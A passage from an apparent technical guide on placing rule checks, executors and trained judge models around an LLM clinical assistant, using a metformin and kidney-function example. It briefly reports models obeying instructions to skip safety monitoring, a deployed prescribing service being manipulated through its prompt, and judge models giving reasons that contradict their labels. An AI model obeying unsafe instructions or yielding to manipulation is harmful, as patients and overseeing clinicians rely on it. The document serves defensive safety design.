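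Some notes are also more trustworthy than others. The clinical researchers interviewed for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) wanted the model to use less reliable notes only as background, and to rank its findings by the quality of their source. A rule's record could include a similar ranking, for example by giving an eGFR from a laboratory field priority over any that a doctor typed into a note.

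### Converting units and dates

A correctly calculated number can still be the wrong measurement for a rule. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. His creatinine clearance, an older estimate of kidney function, is 25 mL/min. His eGFR is about 49 mL/min/1.73 m² by the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, a standard formula. Software that mistakes his creatinine clearance for an eGFR would block metformin, although the rule permits it.

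Units need similar care. A creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL is about 124 µmol/L, so a program that ignores the unit could be wrong by a factor of almost 90. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes software that stores each number unconverted, alongside the original test name, unit and laboratory reference range. A rule executor can convert the value when necessary, and a reviewer can still see what the laboratory reported.

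Software can misdate a result because notes often repeat old ones. A discharge summary from this week might mention an eGFR of 52 from two years ago. If the software gives that result the date of the summary, the result appears to fall within the metformin rule's 12-month limit, when the patient's eGFR should count as unknown. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of errors in medical calculations, classes a value from the wrong time-point as an extraction error, alongside wrong values and wrong units.

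### Matching names to standard codes

A rule about metformin has to recognise Glucophage, a brand of metformin, and Janumet, a tablet that combines it with sitagliptin. Standard vocabularies supply these links:

- RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, connects brand names and products to their ingredients.
- The Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system, from the World Health Organization, sorts drugs into classes.
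- LOINC gives codes to laboratory tests and other measurements.

The metformin rule should match on the ingredient. ATC puts metformin alone in one group and its combinations with other diabetes drugs in another, so a rule written for the first group would miss combinations such as Janumet. A rule against a whole class of drugs, such as the one Zheng and colleagues propose for cetuximab, needs to match on the class. For laboratory tests, LOINC has separate codes for eGFR results from different formulas, so the rule has to list every code the hospital uses.

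Standard vocabularies do not cover everything that doctors write. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of matching 5,360 drug mentions from clinic notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to standard labels. Comparing the text directly gave the right label for 81.3% of mentions. Tidying punctuation and spelling variants raised this to 86.7%, and a hand-made list of local aliases raised it to 93.6%. Using public RxNorm synonyms without the local list gave only 74.2%. A language model proposed most of the reference labels, and the labels shared some terminology with the system under test, so these figures may overstate the benefit of the local list. The gain from local aliases is still plausible, because clinics have their own abbreviations.

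Besides recognising the drug, the software must tell advice to take metformin from advice to stop it. When Jiang and colleagues audited a random sample of mentions in clinic notes, the drug label was correct in 92% of valid mentions, but the label for the action, such as starting or stopping, was correct in only 53%. A model's draft may be clearer than clinic notes, particularly if the developer has it put each drug and action in separate fields.

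The record's medication list cannot simply replace the notes. Jiang and colleagues extracted drug mentions from the notes, and only 16.7% exactly matched an entry in the structured list for the same visit. Allowing matches by ingredient or broad drug category, within 30 days either way, raised the share to 90.2%. Differences in naming and timing probably explain much of the gap, but a match by category can pair two different drugs. That may be acceptable for research, but an interaction check needs the specific drug.

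Laboratory test names also change over time. The myeloma project reconciled names from more than two decades of free-text entry at one institution into 731 standard codes and an index of aliases. A model can suggest a code for an unfamiliar name, but a person or a fixed table should confirm it. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, treats any code from the model as a candidate and maps laboratory findings to LOINC without a model. That mapping covered only 28.9% of the findings, mostly because the rest were descriptions such as "anion-gap metabolic acidosis" instead of single test results.

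### Marking what is unknown

The three-valued logic in the metformin rule works only if the software reports a missing fact as missing. Developers can ask for this explicitly. In *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a prostate cancer study, the model must return an empty value for anything the text does not mention and is instructed not to infer a diagnosis from a medication alone.

Other systems fill in missing facts. *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) found that about 20% of one clinic's prescription records lacked key entries, and filled in missing daily quantities with the typical value for the drug. This can be reasonable for studying averages, but in a safety rule it would replace a patient's missing eGFR with a value typical of other patients. Zhong and colleagues tell their model to answer "false" when a note does not mention a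 yes-or-no risk factor. Many risk scores make the same assumption, but it would be dangerous in a rule that checks for a recent kidney injury.

Models have difficulty distinguishing "no" from "not documented" consistently. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two sizes of GPT-5.4 answer 17 questions about discharge summaries with yes, no or not documented, using three differently worded prompts. When the wording changed the smaller model's answer, "not documented" was one of the conflicting answers 98.1% of the time, and the remaining conflicts were between yes and no. Murin had no reference answers, so the results measure consistency, not accuracy. They suggest that a rule is more reliable when it acts on a "yes" than when it requires a "no" before allowing something. Switching between the two model sizes changed the answers more than rewording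 the prompt did, so a hospital cannot assume that a new model will distinguish "no" from "not documented" in the same way.

### The Color Health and UCSF study

Al-Dajani and colleagues tested extraction inside a working rule system, the Color Health tool for cancer workups. The model answers plain questions, such as whether the patient has positive lymph nodes, using structured fields, notes and PDFs. It gives an explanation with each answer and the sentences it relied on. A clinician can correct any answer before using the recommendations, and the rules then use the corrected answer.

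The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) supplied de-identified records for 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer. The team processed each patient's records twice, once with the records up to diagnosis and once with everything up to the start of treatment. A primary care physician reviewed the extracted facts and then the recommended workup items, the tests and scans the patient should have before treatment.

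| | Extracted facts | Workup items |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,532 | 2,971 |
| Physician's changes | 260 (2.1%) | 135 (4.5%) |
| Valid corrections | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Changes due to the study's data format | 0.7% | – |
| Physician's own errors | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Wrong inferences accounted for 40.4% of the valid corrections to facts. In one case, the model inferred that a patient was postmenopausal because she was over 50, and the physician changed the answer to unknown. Another 36.6% came from errors in date calculation, such as classifying a 56-year-old as over 65. The remaining 23.0% came from ambiguous questions. For instance, a question about "advanced disease (stage III)" could also get a "yes" for a patient with stage IV cancer.

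Date errors made up an even larger share of the corrections to workup items (47.2%). Some of these errors did not affect the recommendation. One explanation gave a 55-year-old's age as 62, but genetic testing was still appropriate because both ages are below the guideline's limit of 65.

Al-Dajani and colleagues attributed 39.2% of the corrections to workup items to clinical judgement and 13.6% to wrong inferences, but the two categories are hard to tell apart. In one correction classed as clinical judgement, the system had recommended a PET-CT scan because it interpreted kidney failure and an enlarged heart as signs of organ involvement. The physician removed the scan because the cancer had caused neither. This could equally count as a wrong fact, so the 4.2% does not cleanly separate the system's errors from a doctor's decision to depart from the guideline.

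The median review of the facts took 2.3 minutes for colon cancer and 5.2 minutes for breast cancer, and the median review of the workup items took 2.1 minutes for both. Clinicians reportedly spend hours on new cases, so these reviews were quick, but their speed also casts some doubt on the error rates. The system extracted about 89 facts per run for breast cancer, so the physician had roughly 3.5 seconds for each. That is enough time to notice an odd answer, but probably not to check the cited sentences for most facts, let alone search the record for what the model had missed.

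The study's only reviewer was a physician employed by the developer. It had no independent reference standard, because nobody answered the questions from the records without first seeing the system's answers. The 1.3% is therefore the rate of errors that this physician noticed and the study team accepted as valid. The true rate could be higher, and the study gives no way to estimate by how much.

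### How small errors add up

Most rules need more than one fact. If each fact is wrong 1.3% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that a rule has five correct facts is

0.987⁵ ≈ 0.937

or about 94%. With ten facts it falls to 88%, and with twenty to 77%. The Color Health system extracted about 63 facts per run, so on the same assumptions more than half of its runs would contain at least one wrong fact.

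Errors may not be independent, because one cause can make several facts wrong. A wrong date of birth affects every age limit, and a badly written note can mislead the model on several questions. The results of Schwethelm and colleagues suggest that errors do cluster. Past medical histories had about 12 items on average. If the model got 95.2% of items right and its errors were independent, about 55% of histories would be entirely correct. The doctors found that 72.8% were. Differences in history length would explain some of this gap, but probably not all.

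Clustering of errors can only raise the share of cases in which a rule with five facts has them all right. That share would be 98.7% if the errors always fell on the same patients, and 93.5% if no two errors ever fell on the same patient. So 94% is already close to the worst case for that error rate.

The error rate is the weaker assumption, since 1.3% is an average over easy and hard facts. If one of the five facts depends on scattered notes and is wrong 10% of the time, all five are right in only about 85% of cases. But many errors do no harm. The metformin rule, for example, gives the same verdict whether the software reads an eGFR of 52 or 55.

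Clustered errors matter more when a hospital relies on a second check, because a second reading by the same model, or from the same faulty note, may repeat the first mistake. In the Veterans Affairs case, one software error affected a whole stream of prescriptions, so comparing patients' records with each other would not have revealed it.

### Reducing the errors

Date errors are the easiest to remove, because ordinary code can do the arithmetic once it has the right dates. Al-Dajani and colleagues plan to use code this way. Zhong and colleagues measured the benefit of a similar change on 1,100 test cases from 55 medical calculators. A small model they trained for the task answered 69.5% correctly when it did everything itself. Accuracy was 86.7% when a trained model of the same size only extracted the values and code did the calculation.

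The extraction model got 97.5% of individual values right, but the final answers were again much less accurate. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 came from extraction errors and 66 from errors in the code, which GPT-5.5 had written. One program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found the shorter name inside the longer one and converted the dose for the wrong steroid. The same kind of error could easily occur in software that searches a model's draft for drug names.

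Code written by people needs checking too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found more than 20 errors in the official calculators of a widely used benchmark, including wrong coefficients in the CKD-EPI formula for eGFR. A hospital should therefore use the laboratory's own eGFR where there is one. Faulty code makes the same error every time, so a good test can expose it and one correction fixes it for every patient. Code can also check for implausible inputs. In *LabFactory* (2026), checks on units and plausible ranges send doubtful values back to the model for another attempt. These checks would catch an eGFR of 520 but miss a wrong value that is plausible, such as 52 instead of 25.

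Showing the clinician the sentence behind each fact helps with errors that code cannot fix, such as assuming that a woman over 50 is postmenopausal. It works best when the model has misread a sentence, because the clinician can see the mistake at once. It works poorly for omissions, the most common error in the study by Schwethelm and colleagues, because there is no sentence to show. The clinician also needs time to read, so asking her to confirm the two or three facts that decided the verdict seems more realistic than asking her to approve 89.

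Escalating a case to a clinician when the record lacks a needed fact protects the patient only if the model reports that fact as unknown. If the model wrongly answers "no" to a question about kidney injury, the case never reaches a clinician. For hard rules, a developer can reduce this risk by accepting a "no" only when the model cites a sentence in the record that explicitly states it, and treating every other "no" as unknown. This will produce more escalations, and a hospital without enough staff to review them would do better to record the fact in a structured field.

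## Placing rules around the model and deciding what happens when one fires

Once the software has a patient's eGFR and its date, the developer still has to choose when the metformin rule runs, because the timing determines what the rule can catch. For the 68-year-old woman with an eGFR of 25 who already takes metformin, the rule can run at any point between her doctor's request for a diabetes plan and the doctor reading the answer.

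| Where the rule runs | What it can guarantee | How a metformin recommendation can still reach the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's instructions | The model received the rule | The model ignores or misapplies it |
| Before the model sees the request | Certain requests never reach the model | The request does not mention metformin, but the draft does |
| At each tool call | The software never carries out a forbidden action | The model gives the advice in its text |
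| On the finished output | No draft that the software recognises as breaking the rule gets out | The software fails to recognise the recommendation |
| In a rule executor that takes the decision | The chosen treatment branch obeys the rule | The model departs from the branch when it writes the plan |

A wrong eGFR can defeat the rule in all five positions.

### In the model's instructions

The easiest way to apply a rule is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. This needs no code and works even for advice that is too vague to encode, such as weighing metformin's benefits and risks below an eGFR of 45. But it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule.

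Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested a general version of this approach in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. They gave 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, instructions that conflicted with patient safety. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, one instruction was to skip recommended blood tests to reduce workload, sometimes presented as urgent or as an order from a supervisor. The model then chose among four actions, including obeying, keeping to the recommended monitoring and asking a clinician for help. In some runs the researchers added a brief reminder, in one of three wordings, to verify or escalate when a request conflicted with safety.

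The models made a potentially harmful choice in 16.6% of responses without the reminder and 10.1% with it, and the rate fell in 19 of the 20 models. A sentence or two of text therefore prevented about two-fifths of these choices, but most remained. The models were also inconsistent. Market Business News reports that when the researchers ran the same combination ten times, all ten responses fell in the same category in 80.4% of cases. In some of the other cases, the models switched between safe and harmful choices.

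The models produced more than 10 million responses, but to only 601 cases, 501 of which were variants of 50 templates. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and do not estimate the risk in deployed systems. The study also tested a general reminder to resist pressure to do something unsafe, not whether a model follows a specific rule such as the one for metformin. *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by False Medical Information, Mount Sinai Study Finds* (Pennic, 2025) describes an earlier Mount Sinai study, which similarly found that a one-line warning made chatbots less likely to repeat false medical information.

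The lung cancer experiments by Lu and colleagues come closer to testing a specific rule. A model with the guideline's entry rules in its prompt finished 20 points behind the executor. The rules did help: with only a list of treatment scenarios, the model chose the right one in 38.3% of cases, about 21 points fewer than with the rules. Further prompting did not close the gap to the executor, and nine worked examples lowered accuracy to 35.4%, even though the executor had supplied their answers. Step-by-step reasoning helped the model find the right broad group of scenarios in 94.2% of cases, the same as the executor, but it often chose the wrong scenario within the group.

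Most of the gap came from metastatic cancer cases, where the guideline requires checking several conditions in a fixed order. In non-metastatic cases, the model with the entry rules was only about four points behind the executor. A single threshold such as metformin's is simpler than the rules for either group, so a current model would probably follow it most of the time.

Instructions in a prompt are also open to manipulation. A model reads the developer's rules, the patient's messages and any pasted documents as one stream of text, and any of these can lead it to break the rule. In 2026, researchers manipulated a prescribing service that was already in use. Software outside the model compares the eGFR with 30 regardless of what anyone types, but if it accepts an eGFR from the conversation, a patient could still mislead it with a false value.

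A rule in the prompt is still worth having alongside a stricter check. If the model leaves metformin out of its first draft, the later check has nothing to correct and the doctor gets her answer sooner.

### Before the model sees the request

Software can apply rules to the request and the patient facts before it calls the model. Rules at this stage are well suited to stopping requests that the system should never handle, such as a patient asking for an opioid, and to dealing with missing facts. If the woman had no eGFR from the past 12 months, the software could ask her doctor for one immediately, instead of letting the model write a plan that someone then has to review.

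Blocking requests works badly for the metformin rule. The doctor asked for a diabetes plan without mentioning metformin, so the software has no drug name to match, and the model may still suggest the drug. Blocking by name could even do harm. If the doctor asks whether to stop metformin now that the patient's eGFR is 25, a rule that blocks every question about metformin in patients with failing kidneys would withhold the advice to stop it.

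A better use of this position is to add the eGFR, its date and the contraindication to the prompt. This makes the relevant fact hard to overlook, but it is still only an instruction, which the model may not follow.

### At each tool call

Besides writing text, some assistants can search the record, order tests or prepare prescriptions by sending structured requests, or tool calls, to other software. A tool call for a prescription might have separate fields for the patient, the drug and the dose, which a rule can check without interpreting prose. The rule can guarantee that the software never issues a prescription that fails the check, as long as every prescription is checked before it reaches the pharmacy.

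Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, describe a rule layer built at Duke University that checks whether the patient identifier in each tool call exactly matches the one for the current session. If it does not, the layer blocks the output immediately and does not let the model retry, because an action on the wrong patient may be irreversible.

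This check is just as important when the model only looks something up, because without it the model could pass another patient's eGFR to the metformin rule.

Another rule in the Duke system requires every treatment recommendation or diagnosis to have at least one source that a tool has verified. A hospital could make this stricter for metformin by refusing any prescription until the software itself has retrieved the patient's eGFR.

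A tool call may not contain the information a rule needs. For example, a request to renew prescription number 4471 does not include the drug's name, so the software has to look up the prescription before it can apply the metformin rule. A larger gap is that the model can give advice without a tool call. If it writes "continue metformin" and the doctor renews the prescription herself, the check never runs.

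### On the finished output

A check on the finished draft covers advice that never becomes a tool call, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Its main weakness is that it may misread what the draft recommends.

Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by making the model attach a "safety card" to each response. The card has seven fields, including the model's confidence, any missing information and the type of action on a scale from A0 to A7. Treatment recommendations are A6 and diagnoses are A7. Fifteen fixed rules then test the card, the response's text and the context. For example, a response sent directly to a patient must not be A6 or A7, and a response of A3 or above must recommend escalation if the model's confidence is low.

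Code can test the card easily, but the model fills it in and may make mistakes. It could label a response as general education (A2) and still include a specific dose. Wu and colleagues therefore also search the text for doses, prescribing language and definite diagnoses, and compare the results with the declared type. Such searches miss indirect wording such as "She can carry on with her usual tablets", which recommends metformin to this patient without naming the drug or a dose.

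The software must also hold back the text until the check is complete. Many chat products display words as the model produces them, so a doctor could read a recommendation before it is corrected. Correcting a recommendation after she has read it is much weaker protection than never showing it to her.

This is the most important check for an assistant that only drafts text. An assistant that can also prescribe needs the check on tool calls too.

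### In a rule executor that takes the decision

The checks described so far let the model decide and then try to catch its mistakes. MedDEx, the system that Lu and colleagues built, takes the decision away from the model. It turns each guideline into a rule pack with three parts:

- P, the conditions to look up in the patient's record
- F, the rules for calculating anything the record does not state directly
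- G, a graph of decisions in which each branch tests conditions and leads to another branch or to a treatment

With x for the record and R for the rule executor, the whole process is:

```
(ŝ, e) = LLM(read, x, P)
s      = ŝ ∪ F(e)
O      = R(s)
y      = LLM(write, x, s, G_O)
```

Lu and colleagues did not build a rule pack for diabetes, but the metformin case would run as follows.

1. The model reads the record and fills in the conditions it can find directly (ŝ), such as type 2 diabetes and current use of metformin. It also collects raw evidence (e) for the calculations. If the laboratory had reported only a creatinine, the evidence would be the patient's age, her sex and a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL.
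2. Ordinary code calculates an eGFR of 25 from the evidence and adds it to the other conditions. The result is the full patient state, s.
3. The executor follows the graph from its starting point and tests the patient state at each branch. It returns O, the set of permitted decisions, which here contains only diabetes treatments without metformin. The same patient state always gives the same O.
4. The model writes the plan, y, from the record, the patient state and the part of the guideline that belongs to the permitted decisions (G_O).

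The benefit depends on how fully the guideline determines the answer. MEGA-CDP is a benchmark of 7,458 cases based on 440 guideline decision trees. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, MedDEx agreed with the guideline's conclusion in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.2% when the model used the same guideline without MedDEx. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 92.2% and 74.3%.

On MedGUIDE, a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions, MedDEx with Qwen3-8B scored 69.7%. This was less than half a point above the best rival, a team of cooperating models, and about one point above Qwen3-8B alone. Lu and colleagues explain that the rules may leave several options, and the model then has to choose among them. The advantage of MedDEx over the best rival was that it made fewer model calls, 2.0 per question compared with 20.7.

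Lu and colleagues compiled the rules from the same decision trees that define the correct conclusions. The comparison is still fair, because they did not use the test answers and every method had the same guideline. But the 96.3% only measures how faithfully a system follows the guideline, and does not show whether the treatment suits the patient.

A third benchmark, LungCURE, is harder because it uses 1,000 real lung cancer cases and the plans that clinicians wrote for them. One task is to work out the TNM stage, which describes the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and any spread to distant organs (M). MedDEx got the exact stage in 18.2% to 31.9% of cases, depending on the model and language, compared with 0.1% to 3.4% for the models alone. In one English test, MedDEx got T right in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%, but all three in only 26.9%. The calculator applies fixed staging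 rules, so many of these errors probably began when the model read the record.

When Lu and colleagues let the model assign the stage without the calculator, accuracy on the exact stage fell by 18.8 points, but agreement with the clinicians' treatment plans fell by only 1.3. The choice of treatment scenario often depends on broader facts, such as whether the cancer has spread at all. Still, a developer should not display a stage as established fact if it is wrong in more than two-thirds of cases.

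MedDEx trailed a competing system, LCAgent, in some tests. With Qwen3-8B on the Chinese cases, LCAgent agreed with the clinicians' plans 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.9% for MedDEx, when both systems received the correct stage. When they had only the record, the figures were 57.4% and 53.9%. LCAgent also uses rules to choose the scenario, so these results do not support leaving that choice to the model, but they suggest that rule-based designs can differ considerably in how well the rest of the system works.

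Another experiment suggests that the benefit comes more from showing the model less text than from having the executor select it. When the model, rather than the executor, chose the scenario, agreement with the clinicians' plans fell by 4.7 points. Agreement fell by 15.7 points when the model was given all nine guideline sections instead of only the relevant one.

One weakness of MedDEx that would matter for the metformin rule is its handling of uncertainty. The stage calculator ignores uncertain descriptions of distant disease, and the last scenario in the list applies to every patient without confirmed spread who matches no earlier scenario. A patient with suspected metastases could therefore be assigned to the branch for operable cancer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the system with its default values for missing facts and did not test a version that abstains. A diabetes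 version would need a separate branch for an unknown eGFR.

The other weakness is in the last step, where the prompt tells the model to stay within the permitted decisions but no software checks that it did. Even when an executor makes the decision, the finished output still needs a check.

### When a trained model judges the output

Some rules depend too much on wording or context for an executor to check. Suppose a hospital forbids advice on how to avoid ethics review. A model might suggest calling a clinical study "quality improvement", and no list of forbidden phrases would reliably catch that. Developers can instead train a second model to read the rule and judge the answer.

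The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes MedGuard, a family of models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters that judge whether a response is safe. MedGuard takes the response, the available context and a scope that specifies which criteria to apply, and returns a label, Safe or Unsafe, with a written reason. A response is Safe only if the available information supports that judgement, so an unresolved safety concern also counts as Unsafe. The surrounding application then accepts the response, requests a revision or sends it to a person.

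Under this cautious default, MedGuard gives the same Unsafe label to two problems that need different responses. A draft that recommends metformin at an eGFR of 25 breaks the rule, and the model can repair it. If the eGFR is missing, a clinician needs to find it. The application has to work out from the written reason which problem occurred.

The developers trained a specialist model to interpret rules in three stages. They first continued its general training on medical literature, clinical guidelines and safety protocols. They then fine-tuned it on responses with reliable Safe or Unsafe labels. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on two tasks: picking the rule that best explained why one of two responses was unsafe, and judging whether a case was safe and how it related to a given rule. The model earned a reward for a good explanation only if its judgement was also correct. The developers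 paraphrased each rule in several ways so that the model would learn its meaning instead of its wording.

The specialist, five others and a general safety judge then helped to train MedGuard itself. The rule training is meant to let the judge apply a reworded or updated rule without retraining from scratch. The developers report that it gives better explanations of its rule-based judgements at all three sizes. On their own benchmark of 11 tests, the models had average F1 scores of 82.3%, 82.4% and 87.4%. These scores reflect all of the training, so they do not show how much the rule training contributed.

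F1 scores do not translate directly into error rates, but an example shows the rough scale. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 87% of harmful drafts and 87% of acceptable ones, and 50 of every 1,000 drafts are harmful. For every 1,000 drafts, it would miss 6 or 7 harmful ones and flag about 124 acceptable ones. A rule executor with the right facts makes no such errors on the metformin threshold.

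A statistical judge is also much harder to audit than explicit rules, and retraining it may change verdicts that used to be correct. The reasons it writes don't reliably show why it reached a verdict. While training a related specialist to detect unsupported claims, the MedGuard developers found that it sometimes identified the right evidence, explained it reasonably and still gave the wrong label. They changed the training to discourage this.

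The training data also reflect policies that a hospital may not want. For one set of examples, the developers labelled every recorded drug interaction Unsafe, including minor ones. A judge trained on these labels could produce many of the low-value alerts that doctors already override. Automated checks, not physicians, controlled the quality of the written reasons in the prescription data.

A sensible compromise is to give the judge narrow questions and leave the decision to the executor. Lyu and colleagues found that a model that misapplied their rule about crisis resources could nearly always tell whether a reply contained such a resource. For metformin, the judge could be asked only whether the draft recommends starting or continuing the drug, and could answer yes, no or unclear. The executor would then compare the eGFR with 30. If the judge also gives an overall opinion, it should be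 able to add a restriction but never cancel a hard rule.

### The four verdicts

The rule layer of Wu and colleagues gives each output one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The output goes to the user | The eGFR is 52 and no other rule fires |
| Repair | The model gets the draft back with the broken rule named | The draft recommends metformin at an eGFR of 25 |
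| Escalate | A clinician gets the case | The draft recommends metformin and the eGFR is missing |
| Block | The software withholds the output and does not ask for another | A tool call names a different patient |

"Allow" means only that no rule fired.

When several rules fire on one draft, the strictest verdict wins. Block takes priority over escalate, escalate over repair, and repair over allow. If these verdicts count as 3, 2, 1 and 0, and v₁ to vₙ are the results of the individual rules, the verdict on the draft is

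V = max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

Suppose the draft recommends metformin at an eGFR of 25 and also an antibiotic for a patient with no allergy record. The metformin rule triggers a repair and the antibiotic rule triggers escalation. Escalation takes priority, so the draft goes to a clinician. This order makes sense because the model cannot supply the missing allergy history and may invent one if prompted to repair the draft.

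The clinician should see every rule that fired, not only the one that determined the verdict. Otherwise she might fill in the allergy history and release a plan that still contains metformin. The software should also run the rules again on her changes before releasing the draft.

The software should show users why it withheld an output. Wu and colleagues replace withheld outputs with a fixed message, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. That may be adequate for a patient, but a doctor needs a message that names the rule and gives the eGFR and its date. If no clinician is available to review an escalated case, the draft should stay withheld, because releasing it after a delay would mean allowing it without review.

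### How many times to try a repair

Repairs work best with specific instructions. For the woman with failing kidneys, the instruction could include the name of the metformin rule, her eGFR and a requirement to leave the rest of the plan unchanged. MedGuard's training includes a task that could help, in which a specialist learns to locate the sentence that causes the problem, or the gap between two sentences where a warning is missing.

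The rule layer must then run every rule again, because a repair can introduce a new error. The model might replace metformin with exenatide, an injectable diabetes drug whose original twice-daily form is also unsuitable for patients with severe kidney disease.

Wu and colleagues allow at most two repairs. If the draft still breaks a rule, the verdict changes to escalate. The limit saves time and gives the model fewer chances to recommend metformin in words that the software does not recognise.

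Suppose that on every attempt a stubborn model has an 18% chance of dropping metformin, an 80% chance of recommending it in a way the software catches, and a 2% chance of recommending it in a way the software misses. With unlimited repairs, every draft eventually passes, and

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18) = 10%

of cases end with a hidden recommendation. With the first draft and two repairs, the figure is

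0.02 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8²) ≈ 4.9%

and about 51% of cases go to a clinician. The limit roughly halves the hidden recommendations in this example, but a hospital that used such a model would need a lot of reviewers. It would do better to choose another model.

Repairs also depend on whether the model can produce the required format. Software cannot read the safety card if the model leaves out a field or makes an error in the JSON, a common text format for structured data. In the Duke system, the other checks still run so that the repair instruction can list every problem they find. But a model that fails at the format once tends to fail again. The model with the most format failures recovered in fewer than 10% of repairs, compared with 75% to 96% for three models with fewer format errors. Wu and colleagues also tried prompts that guide the model back to the format. A developer should check how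 reliably a model fills in the card before relying on repairs.

### When the decision is right but the text is wrong

When software stores the decision separately from the text, a rule layer can correct the decision but leave the wrong advice in the text the doctor reads. After a repair, the structured field may read "stop metformin" while a paragraph still recommends 1000 mg twice daily. The software may also block a tool call to renew a drug while the model's reply to the doctor lists the drug as renewed. In MedDEx, the executor could choose a branch without metformin, and the model could mention the drug anyway when it writes the plan.

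The doctor will probably act on what she reads, so the rule has to cover the text as well as the field. For a patient who already takes metformin and has an eGFR of 25, the possible combinations include these:

| Structured decision | Text of the plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stop metformin | "Stop metformin because her eGFR is 25" | Allow |
| Stop metformin | "Continue metformin 1000 mg twice daily" | Repair |
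| Stop metformin | "Continue her usual tablets" | Escalate |
| None | Does not mention metformin | Repair, but only if a further rule requires it |

Searching for the word "metformin" would wrongly flag the correct advice to stop the drug and miss the advice about her usual tablets. The software has to determine what the text recommends, and when it cannot, the three-valued logic sends the case to a clinician.

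The last combination is the easiest to overlook. The metformin rule forbids recommending the drug, so a model can satisfy it by deleting every mention. That works for a patient who has never taken metformin, but this woman would go home and keep taking her tablets. The hospital needs a companion rule that if a patient takes metformin and her latest eGFR is below 30, the plan must include an instruction for the doctor to stop it. The metformin label supports both rules.

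A developer can prevent many of these contradictions by having ordinary software print the medication list from the fields the rules have checked. The model writes only the explanation around the list. After a repair, it should write the whole explanation again, because editing one sentence may leave the old recommendation in another. The result may read stiffly, and the explanation still needs its own check, but a doctor who looks only at the medication list will see the decision that passed the rules.

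## Testing and releasing a new rule, including in an emergency

Once the hospital has written the metformin rule and decided where it runs, it still has to check that the rule works on the hospital's own patients. The usual order is clinical sign-off, hand-written test cases, replay on past records, silent running on live cases and a staged release. The hospital also needs a rehearsed way to withdraw the rule.

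### Sign-off and test cases

The clinicians who sign off the rule approve its English wording and its decision table. Before testing, they should also decide what result would stop the release, such as a single missed contraindication, because a team that has already seen a failure will be tempted to explain it away.

Test cases check that the code matches what the clinicians approved. Positive cases should make the rule fire and negative cases should not. Ordinary cases rarely expose a mistake, so most of the effort should go into awkward ones:

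| Draft and patient facts | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Start metformin; eGFR 29 | Repair |
| Start metformin; eGFR 30 | Allow |
| Start metformin; laboratory reports eGFR as ">90" | Allow |
| Continue Janumet; eGFR 25 | Repair |
| Stop metformin; eGFR 25 | Allow |
| Start metformin; the only eGFR is a preliminary 25 | Escalate |
| Start metformin; laboratory corrects an eGFR of 52 to 25 | Repair |

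The ">90" case matters because some laboratories report any high eGFR this way, and software that expects a number may treat the result as missing. Someone other than the programmer should write the expected verdicts, since a programmer who misread the rule would probably repeat the mistake in them.

Negative cases, in which a rule should not fire, are easy to neglect. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faulty alerts from several healthcare organisations. Some fired when they should not have, and others failed to fire. A common cause was a list of drug routes that included some through which little of the drug reaches the bloodstream. A test with an eye drop or a skin cream would expose this error.

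The team should run the tests with all the other rules switched on, in case the new rule contradicts one of them.

### How many tests are enough

A rule that compares an eGFR with 30 needs only a few tests, because the rule executor gives the same result every time. Parts that use a language model, such as software that works out whether a draft recommends metformin, need more tests, because a team cannot test every possible sentence and has to estimate the failure rate from a sample.

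Suppose the software fails in a proportion p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above this bound, a clean run would be less than 5% likely. The approximation is poor for very small samples, so this table uses the exact formula:

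| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Duke requires at least five cases and 30 runs for prompts shared by small groups. That may be enough for a summary that the user checks, but it is far too few for a hard rule. A hospital can work backwards from the harm it will accept. If it expects 400 drafts a year that recommend metformin to patients with an eGFR below 30, and wants to miss no more than one on average, it needs a failure rate below 1 in 400. Showing that takes about 1,200 tests with no failures.

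The tests have to be cases in which the rule should fire. If 1 draft in 500 recommends metformin to a patient who shouldn't take it, a random sample of 200 drafts has a 67% chance of containing no such case. A clean result would then give some evidence about false blocks but none about missed contraindications. The team would need about 100,000 random drafts to collect 200 relevant ones, so it is better to search for suitable patients.

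The tests also have to be independent. Two hundred drafts made by changing the patient's name in one template are closer to a single test. If the team fixes a failure and the software then passes the same 200 cases, the 1.5% bound does not apply, because the team has fitted the software to those cases. The team has to test it on new cases.

### Replay on past records

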